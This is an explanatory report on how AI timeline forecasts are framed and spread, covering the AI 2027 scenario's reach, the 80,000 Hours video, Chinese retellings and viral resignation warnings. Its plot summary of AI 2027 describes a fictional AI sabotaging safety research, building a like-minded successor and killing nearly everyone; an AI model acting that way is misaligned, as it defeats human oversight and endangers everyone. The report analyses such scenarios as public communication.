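# How AI timeline forecasts spread and how people react to them

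## What is an AI timeline forecast, and who hears it?

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI about as capable as people across most mental work. According to the review of methods in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029 in 1999 and has kept that date since.

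In 2020, users of the public forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in about 2070, but by early 2026 their forecast had moved to about 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). People who expect AGI within a few years are said to have "short timelines". Some of them now appear in newspapers, on YouTube and before the US Senate.

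### What a forecast has to contain

A full forecast needs a milestone, a date and a probability, such as "a 50% chance by the end of 2032 that AI can do nearly any remote job." Many circulating forecasts lack at least one of these. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review of the field published on October 8, 2026, includes a prediction for the following year that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Another of its predictions is about a US state passing a law on consumers' AI agents. Anyone can look up in a year whether that happened, but to judge the AGI prediction, someone would first have to decide what counts as AGI.

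The prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is a similar case. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, first had to define the phrase precisely enough for the prediction to be proved true or false. Under that definition, it put the chance at around 6%. Someone using a looser definition could have given a much higher probability from the same evidence.

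### Two people who both say "2027"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the word AGI only as a loose label and forecasts narrower milestones instead. Four of them come up constantly:

- An Automated Coder (AC) exists when, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has it, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work.
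- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. As a working test, the group asks whether the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare.
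- Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The group makes "much better" exact by requiring a lead over the best humans twice as large as their own lead over the median professional.

An AC makes experiments faster to build. A SAR also chooses which experiments are worth running, so AI research no longer needs humans and progress may start to accelerate itself. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion, and they disagree about how long it would take. The AI Futures Project recorded that in December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of AC and a 60% chance within three years. So a person with Lifland's views who said "2027" and meant AC would still have thought it 40% likely that superintelligence was more than three years further off, but a listener could have taken "2027" as the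 date for superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think SAR likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but give TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Forecasts also differ in whether the milestone is an ability or its consequences. A system may exist inside one company well before anyone else can use it, and longer still before it shows up in employment figures. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may be counting down to when they casually speak of "timelines": an AI system with particular abilities, an impact in the physical world, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter,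 AI running AI research without human involvement, a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone.

### One belief, several dates

Suppose two people do agree on the milestone. They still have to squeeze a spread of probabilities into something they can say aloud. Here is an invented forecaster's view of when TED-AI will arrive:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total at year's end |
|---|---|---|
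| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. The median year, by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, is 2030, because the cumulative probability is 47% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030. The forecaster can therefore say "2027" to one person and "2030" to another without changing a number in the table. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the chance in the table that TED-AI will not arrive that year is 84%.

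The mode and median differ like this because the distributions are lopsided, since AI could arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past. Lifland's December 2025 distribution for AC had a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085, so the first two points are five years apart and the last two more than fifty. The best-known case of confusion between mode and median involves *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario whose title gives its authors' modal year, although their medians were later. Several newspapers then compared that mode with a newer median as if the two were the same kind of number. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this mistake.

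People can also easily drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It also asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answer was 2050. A person who held both of those beliefs would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), but a summary that dropped the condition would report 50%. That person's unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts' conditional forecast reaches 75%.

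### Where the numbers come from

Five kinds of forecast make up most of what people pass around.

In an expert survey, researchers send a questionnaire to people who work on AI and report the median answer, which depends heavily on how the question is worded. In one 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, respondents gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour, a gap of 69 years between two events that sound nearly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is also demanding, since it requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

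Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone and reward accuracy with points or money. To judge accuracy, they need questions with checkable answers, so they often define a narrower milestone that is easier for AI to reach. In a mid-2026 snapshot, the Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI, so someone looking for a date to quote could use either.

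Quantitative models extend a measured trend to the level at which the milestone is expected. The AI Futures Project began with time horizons, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. The forecasters guess what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder (AC), extend the trend to that point, and adjust for AI speeding up its own development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI revenue and coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. For uplift, the forecasters subtract one to get the gain and estimate how fast the gain doubles, so an uplift of 1.5 would go to 2, then 3, then 5. These forecasts still involve a good deal of judgement. Only some of the original model's inputs are based on data,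 and in December 2025 Lifland manually moved its median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for mistakes in the model.

A narrative scenario describes one possible future as a story. In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Lifland said the motive for *AI 2027* was a lack of good scenarios that play events all the way through. Such a story is vivid and specific, but readers have to look elsewhere to learn how likely its authors think that future is.

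The last type of forecast comes from company leaders, who usually make their predictions in interviews and essays and rarely explain how they reached them. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They know things that outsiders don't, but they also run the firms spending the most on AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that bold forecasts and heavy investment can reinforce each other without either being independent evidence. Journalists have contrasted the leaders' statements with surveys. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compares Mark Zuckerberg's claim about superintelligence with the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

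### Who hears them, and where

Many forecasts start in the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, forecasters, funders and writers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Its members argue in newsletters and on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. Kokotajlo posted an early scenario on LessWrong in 2021, and the EA Forum post announcing *AI 2027* included a request that members share it, especially with skeptics and people new to the subject. Some staff at AI companies belong to this group. Forecasters use their reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the staff then read the forecasts as an outsider's estimate of where that work is heading.

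Forecasts also reach people beyond these insiders who follow AI closely on X and Reddit, and then a broader audience for long interviews and explanatory videos, such as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). The press reaches an even wider audience. Forecasts move quickly between these channels. The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast on its blog on November 10, 2026, and Kokotajlo shared it on X the next day. On November 12, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported it in Chinese, under a headline saying that a former OpenAI researcher had changed position and that a superhuman AI researcher might come next year. Within another week, Mowshowitz discussed it alongside three YouTube talks and a podcast interview by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

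Politicians hear some forecasters in person. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, as the AI Futures Project noted on its blog.

The general public is the largest audience and probably hears the least detail. It also expects slower progress. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the public gave a median of 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-term questions), according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that forecasters in the previous year's survey overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In a comment on the group's December 2025 post, a reader who works in venture capital offered one explanation, saying that well-educated friends gave up on the material at once because of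 "too many acronyms".

### What leaves a trace

Anyone can reconstruct much of a forecast's route, because posts have dates and authors, and forecasters and survey teams publish their results. Its reach is harder to establish. People usually cite a view count, which is a loose measure of how many people saw a post. X's *About view counts* explains that any logged-in user who views a post adds to the count, whether in the home feed, in search or on a profile, and so do authors who look at their own posts. One person who sees a post on a computer and again on a phone counts twice, while views of a post embedded on another website do not count. A million views might therefore represent far fewer than a million people, and the count doesn't show how many of them read to the end or agreed.

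Surveys come closer to measuring what people believe, especially when the same people answer twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important AI would be by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Their stated beliefs changed, but new models and new forecasts both came out in those nine months, and we can't separate the effects of the two using these averages.

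Even forecasters who keep careful records do not always know why their forecasts changed. In the history that the AI Futures Project compiled, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of that year. Lifland wrote "I forget why I updated", and guessed that spending time around people with shorter timelines was part of the reason.

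## How did AI 2027 reach millions of people?

The AI Futures Project put *AI 2027* online on April 3, 2025, as an illustrated website with a PDF and an audio version. Almost a million people visited in the first few weeks, and by the end of the year one video about the story had 8.9 million views. The forecasters and the video's makers have published their figures and their guesses about why it spread.

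### The story and its writers

AI 2027 is a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI, which held up well. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later. The job limited what Kokotajlo could say in public, so Kokotajlo could not publish the promised continuation until after a well-publicised break with the company in 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander tells this history in *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten essay that launched the scenario.

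Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, the founder of a group that advises politicians on AI, joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, made the forecasts for computing power and security. Alexander then volunteered to rewrite the text. Lifland said on AXRP that Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a lot to its success, because each rewrite made the story more engaging.

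The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and by early 2026 its AI helps it make software progress one and a half times as fast as humans could alone. In early 2027 China steals the company's best model. Over the rest of the year, AI takes over OpenBrain's coding and then its research, and keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down.

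In AI 2027's "race" ending, the company carries on with its AI. The AI designs a successor that shares its own goals, officials hand over more and more decisions, and robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, although the company has only a few months to check it. Humanity survives, but a few dozen tech executives and US officials hold most of the power.

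AI 2027 has two endings partly because its authors worried that a single one would make them look too confident. Lifland also said they tried for a while to write a good ending in which a slowdown of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe, but could not think of one that seemed realistic.

AI 2027 describes events moving faster than some of its authors expected. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028, and the others' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander said they kept the original date because 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because it "would be annoying to change". The essay suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile" fast one, meaning that the authors thought events would probably go more slowly but could not rule out this speed. The audience was also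 larger than they expected. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what the team had thought possible.

### The first weeks

Many of the people who later discussed *AI 2027* had seen it before it came out. More than 100 people commented on drafts. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project thanks the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose recommendation appears at the top of the scenario, as well as Mowshowitz and several people who soon published criticisms or defences of it. Austin Chen, who approved the group's request for donations on the funding site Manifund, wrote on the group's page there that an early version had been a little disappointing, with "too many cooks in the kitchen", but that the finished product was polished. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs LessWrong, designed and built the website.

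The launch relied on other people's existing audiences. Alexander and Kokotajlo appeared on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers at length. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he rarely does podcasts but hoped "my celebrity will get people to pay attention" to Kokotajlo. He compared this to sending a Hollywood actor along with an aid expert to talk about a famine. The interview had 166,000 views within weeks.

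More invitations followed. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that team members appeared on shows including the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork* and those of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the national security site Lawfare. The team also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Other people covered the scenario independently. The statistician Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, argued on their own podcast about whether an AI could manipulate people. One YouTuber went through the scenario page by page, declined to give an opinion, asked viewers for theirs and got 575 comments. Someone else made a clip of an anime girl dancing in front of the website's panel of statistics, and a San Francisco bar played it at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

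The team had also given critics a reason to take part. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast and $2,500 for a good rival scenario, and it invited skeptics to bet. It soon confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the new scenario would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The team wins $800 if the new scenario proves as accurate and pays $100 if it does not, so it profits on average if its chance of winning is above one in nine. Even so, the team member who announced the bet thought it was "basically giving money away".

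In the first rival scenario, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The team replied that it had left such shocks out of its own story because each was unlikely, but that at least one was likely. For example, if three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 66% (1 − 0.7³). This is partly why the team's medians were later than its modal year. Few other scenarios followed, and Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on *AI 2027*, given how much attention it received.

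AI 2027 was still drawing criticism in November 2026, when Kaveh (2026) called it "a foundational text in AI existential risk" and spent most of a long essay, *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, disputing its race ending.

It is unclear how deeply the first visitors engaged with AI 2027. The project had about 5,000 blog subscribers that spring, roughly one for every 200 visitors to the site. Some close readers were impressed but did not accept the scenario's dates. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on the Manifund page that the scenario was substantially faster than Nanda's own forecast but "scarily plausible", and that the public had received it much better than expected. By September 2025 the project had raised about $4.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors.

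### Who read it in government?

The best-documented reader of AI 2027 is Vice President JD Vance. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast that the newspaper published on May 15, 2025, as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). When Douthat interviewed Vance shortly afterwards, Vance brought up AI 2027, saying, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance had not heard the podcast, so he must have come across the paper some other way, but nobody has said how.

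Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race with China. Vance answered, "I don't know." One critic of the scenario took this as evidence that it had failed, because it was meant to show the danger of racing but seemed to have left a powerful reader worrying about China. Another reader thought it remarkable that a vice president would treat a pause as a possibility at all. It is unclear whether the scenario influenced Vance's answer, because Washington was worried about China long before April 2025 and nobody had asked him the same question before he read the scenario.

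Other officials encountered the forecast through a four-hour game the team had developed. In it, 8 to 14 people play the US president, China, company leaders and other roles, starting from the scenario's April 2027. By the middle of 2025 the team had run about 35 of these games, with players including congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That comes to at most about 500 players, far fewer people than the website reached, but each spent four hours on the subject. The team also planned sessions for senior officials in Washington that May.

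Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 is limited evidence of *AI 2027*'s readership, because the senators could have invited Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI employee without having read it. The opening statement, which the AI Futures Project published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 but did not mention *AI 2027*.

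### The 80,000 Hours video

*AI 2027* reached its largest audience through a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and has long encouraged people to work on AI risk. It was the first long film on AI in Context, a YouTube channel the nonprofit started in 2025. The team hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. On Christmas Eve it published a review of this film and its second, which was about the time Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler".

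| | *AI 2027* | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The team labelled the view counts "Dec 2024", a slip for December 2025.

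Of the $160,000, about $50,000 was direct spending and the rest was the team's estimate for about 450 hours of staff time. The total works out to 11 cents per hour of viewing. The team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. At the low end, the equivalent of one hour's reading would cost about $33, which the team still considered cheap compared with other work it funds.

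Likes made up 97.3% of all likes and dislikes, which implies only about 10,000 dislikes, but likes and dislikes together came to about 4% of views. The average share of the video watched is more informative. It was 29%, or nine to ten minutes per view. At most 29% of views, about 2.6 million of the 8.9 million, can therefore have reached the end, and only if everyone else left almost immediately.

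The 80,000 Hours team gave 14 reasons why so many people watched its film, including the subject, the use of a story, a strong opening, an emotional ending, cinematic photography, the presenter Aric Floyd, repeated testing of titles and thumbnails, and a newsletter to 500,000 people. The best outside evidence supports the subject as a reason. The BBC World Service made its own video about *AI 2027*, which did far better than its videos usually do, and the YouTuber Mithuna made another that got 8.1 times that channel's average. Neither had 80,000 Hours' presenter or film crew. But people are more likely to notice and cite successful videos, and nobody has counted the *AI 2027* videos that flopped.

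The team thought that the second film did less well partly because people shared it less in group chats and on social media, as the gap in outside traffic suggests. But if those percentages are shares of views, outside links brought about 356,000 views to the first film and 30,000 to the second. That difference is only about 5% of the 6.2 million views separating the two films. Early sharing may still have mattered if it led YouTube to recommend the first film more widely, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

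Two videos are too few to tell which of the 14 reasons mattered. The films differed in subject, in how much their stories built to a climax, in how new the channel was, and in how long they had been online (by about three months), and any of these could account for the gap in views. Both had the same presenter and a similar look, which might explain why both beat expectations but not why one got more than three times as many views. The MechaHitler film got fewer views even though it had a higher click-through rate and its viewers watched more of it on average and were more likely to give it a like. The popular YouTuber Hank Green told followers to watch it twice, but the team couldn't see any clear effect on its views.

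Some viewers complained that the *AI 2027* film was fear-mongering and too speculative, that it set the US against China, and that its makers were too ready to believe in superintelligence when language models are only "prediction tools". Some also guessed that Floyd was AI-generated. Matt Reardon criticised the film for telling a story without making an argument, and thought the second film did better. This is a fair objection to a film meant to persuade, though the team believed that people kept watching because it was a story. The team had no good data on who was watching or whether the film changed what anyone did, and called this its biggest open question.

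### A year in the title

The forecasters chose the title by survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", his second "Crunchtime 2027" and his third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Others had already persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". The third option came with the web address superintelligence2027.com, so all three had the year in either the title or the address.

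In December 2025, commenters argued about the title *AI 2027* under an unrelated post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity. Yudkowsky said the title gave up credibility in 2027 for the sake of "pretending to be a prophet", and compared trading timelines to trading star signs. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked. He added that, in hindsight, the only better title would have been "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another commenter pointed out that this title would have described the scenario poorly, because only about seven paragraphs cover what superintelligence is like and most of the rest covers how and when it arrives.

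Defenders of the title "AI 2027" thought it would do little harm. One argued that if AI is obviously extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody will care that the date was slightly off, and if it isn't, "AI 2029" would have looked just as foolish. Someone who had influenced the project said that people who believe AI could arrive so soon should say so loudly, so that others can take the danger seriously now and correct them later if they are wrong.

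Neither reply addresses a problem that arose much sooner. Lifland said the name helped focus readers on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. Alexander's launch essay was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people who went straight to the website did not see it. On November 22, 2025, nearly eight months after the launch, the team added a note near the top of the page saying that 2027 had been its modal year. One team member maintained that the site had always made this clear, but if it had, some readers missed it.

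Readers might have taken *AI 2027* as a firm prediction whatever its title. In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Pearl (2026) described publishing a book of hypothetical disasters with a warning not to base decisions on it, then hearing from frightened readers who wanted advice. Pearl concluded that people should treat all such stories as lies. That advice doesn't quite fit *AI 2027*, whose authors wrote on its front page that their goal was "predictive accuracy".

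Some defenders of the title were sure that the year brought in more readers, but nobody tested another title on the website. At least one retelling, Mithuna's video "AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future", drew a large audience without a date in its title. The forecasters used a year in a title again in July 2026, when they published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a plan in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. This time the announcement immediately explained what the year meant and that the scenario was a recommendation, not a prediction.

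### What Chinese readers saw

*AI 2027* reached China within a day. A group of researchers wanted to know how people had retold its story, in which China steals an American company's AI and Chinese AI betrays the Communist Party. They searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs for mentions of *AI 2027*, used an AI research tool to find more, and studied nine items, mostly from April 4 to 7, 2025.

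| Item | Recorded reach | What happened to the China plot |
|---|---|---|
| Article on Sina Finance and The Paper | unknown | Removed from the timeline |
| Thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 views | Discussed openly, often with anger |
| Bilibili video summary | 105 views | Mostly kept, without the protests against the government |
| Bilibili excerpt of the Patel interview | 844 views | Absent, since the excerpt stops early |
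| Weibo post | unknown | A brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | unknown | Kept, with China disguised as "East Big" |
| Post on Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 views | Kept, under the label "science fiction" |
| Tencent News post | 1 like, 1 comment | Removed, apart from a joke |
| Post on the website Yumiok | unknown | Removed |

The researchers' numbers do not support their conclusion that audience engagement was low in every case. The Zhihu thread had nearly as many views as the Patel interview got in its first few weeks, and it accounts for more than 99% of the views they recorded. They could not find a readership figure for the article on Sina Finance and The Paper, which probably had the largest potential audience of the nine.

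Responses on Zhihu were as divided as those in English. Some people called the scenario "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was written to influence US policy, while one person took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. Many objected to China's role as the villain, a complaint that also appeared under the 80,000 Hours video.

The researchers' most ambitious idea was that outsiders could use changes in censorship as a signal of how Beijing views AGI. The *AI 2027* website stayed accessible in China without special software. The researchers suggested that the authorities had not bothered to block it because it had so few readers, and that writers had cut the sensitive parts themselves to protect their accounts. They argued that if Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security, it would block such forecasts more consistently and issue its own official account.

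That could work in principle, but these nine items are weak evidence for it. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether a writer, an editor or an official had made any given cut. Several items say the report has 76 pages when it has 71, so the writers evidently copied from one another, and one writer's omission could turn up in several places. Some gaps have more ordinary explanations. The Bilibili excerpt covers only the first 46 minutes of the interview, so it leaves out a discussion of whether superintelligence can transform science as well as the part about racing China. Interpreting the cuts would also require knowing how the same outlets treat foreign reports on less sensitive subjects, a comparison the study did not make.

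## Why do some warnings spread far more than others?

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The first post had 86 million views by the next morning, as Harding reported in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits*. By the afternoon of September 10, it had more than 150 million, according to Forlini (2026).

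Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon's post, but far fewer people saw those warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Coxon's post with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Warnings can also spread widely without a resignation. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on AI and jobs that eventually passed 80 million views.

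| Author | Date | Position | Views on X | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI's head of alignment (making AI do what people intend) | 6.1 million | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | about 1 million in 48 hours | "the world is in peril" |
| Shumer | February 2026 | Head of a company that sells an AI writing tool | over 80 million | AI will soon take over much of the work people do on a screen |
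| Coxon | September 2026 | Researcher at Anthropic | 169 million in five days | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |

X's own counter confirms the figure for Coxon. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) embeds the post, with the counter at 169 million views, 791,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. The figures for Leike and Sharma are less certain. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives nearly the same numbers, but it also cites Lichtenberg's article, and the numbers may come from there. This uncertainty doesn't matter much because the gap is so wide. Even if Leike's post had twice the reported views, Coxon's would still have had about 14 times as many.

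Journalists counted these views as people. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people must have been smaller, because X's counter includes repeat views. Views of Coxon's post would have had to average 30 seconds to match the 1.4 million hours that viewers spent on the 80,000 Hours film about *AI 2027*.

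None of the three resignation posts is a timeline forecast. Leike and Sharma gave no date. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" implies short timelines, since today's AI would have to become far more powerful by 2030 to kill everyone, but he named no milestone and gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, came closer in a reply, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. But that estimate is compatible with different timelines. Someone could arrive at 10% by being certain that superintelligence will come within the decade and thinking it 10% likely to kill everyone, or by thinking it 20% likely to come and 50% likely to kill everyone if it does.

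### Shumer's essay

Shumer wrote "Something Big Is Happening" for his parents. He had looked for something accurate and easy to follow to send them, found nothing, and wrote it himself over Super Bowl weekend (TBPN Digest, *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay*, 2026). The version that Fortune republished, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), begins with February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were overreacting. Shumer thought AI had reached the same point.

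Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes Shumer's main claims. He repeated a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and said many people in the industry thought this too cautious. He wrote that the ability to cause massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year", although the effects on the economy would take longer to appear. He argued that people who lost work to earlier machines could retrain, whereas AI keeps improving at whatever work people might now retrain for. He named lawyers, programmers, journalists and customer service agents among those at risk.

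He advised people to get their finances in order and start using AI. According to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*, he said on CNBC that the advice to start using AI was his "core message".

The essay is about 5,000 words long. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reports that it had 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two days. Mediaite reported 33 million views and 53,000 likes while the count was still rising. Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, later put it at 80 million views on X alone, and Wikipedia gives more than 80 million.

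Many readers objected that Shumer had something to sell. His company, OthersideAI, makes the writing assistant HyperWrite, and he also backs AI infrastructure companies. Tim Rice of the conservative Daily Wire mocked him as a seller of AI tools who tells people that their only way out is to buy AI tools, though Rice's colleague Matt Walsh called Shumer's piece "a really good article". Shumer's financial interest doesn't show that his claims are wrong, but it is a good reason to check them. It is an even better reason to be careful with his advice, since he stood to gain from people trying AI whether or not it was about to take their jobs. Chilson and Frazier (2026) addressed the claims themselves in *Something big is happening in AI*. They agreed that AI can do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed but called Shumer's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

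Others complained that AI had written the essay. Jeffrey Bilbro, an editor, called it "AI-generated word salad", and Nahman thought a language model had very clearly co-written it. Megan McArdle of the Washington Post replied that if AI-generated word salad could persuade so many people, the critics should expect AI to be more disruptive. That is a fair answer about persuasive writing but weak evidence about whether AI can do a lawyer's or an accountant's job. Nahman disliked the essay but described reading it in bed with a tightening chest before learning anything about its author.

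The critics probably added to the view count. Anyone who quotes an essay on X to make fun of it shows it to more people, and those views are counted too.

### Why Coxon's post and not the others?

According to paddo, Coxon's post spread because his colleagues agreed with it, whereas colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this reply about eight hours after the first post. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

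Hubinger replied early enough to have made a difference, but without hourly counts nobody can tell how many of the first 86 million views came before the reply. Amodei responded too late. He told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but the view count had already reached 169 million that morning, and Osterhout's essay gave the same figure two days later. Agreement from insiders also doesn't guarantee a huge audience. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts it among the earlier warnings that had less effect than Coxon's. And a warning can get tens of millions of views without a public endorsement from the author's colleagues, as Shumer's essay did.

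Lichtenberg puts more weight on Americans' anger about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Several polling groups found that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centers rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Lichtenberg argues that people who already disliked the industry were ready to believe the worst about it.

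This explanation fits Leike and Coxon but not Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning and got about a sixth of the views Leike had got before data centers were a political issue. The public mood may have made Coxon's very large audience possible, but it can't explain why Shumer's post got about 80 times as many views as Sharma's on the same platform in February.

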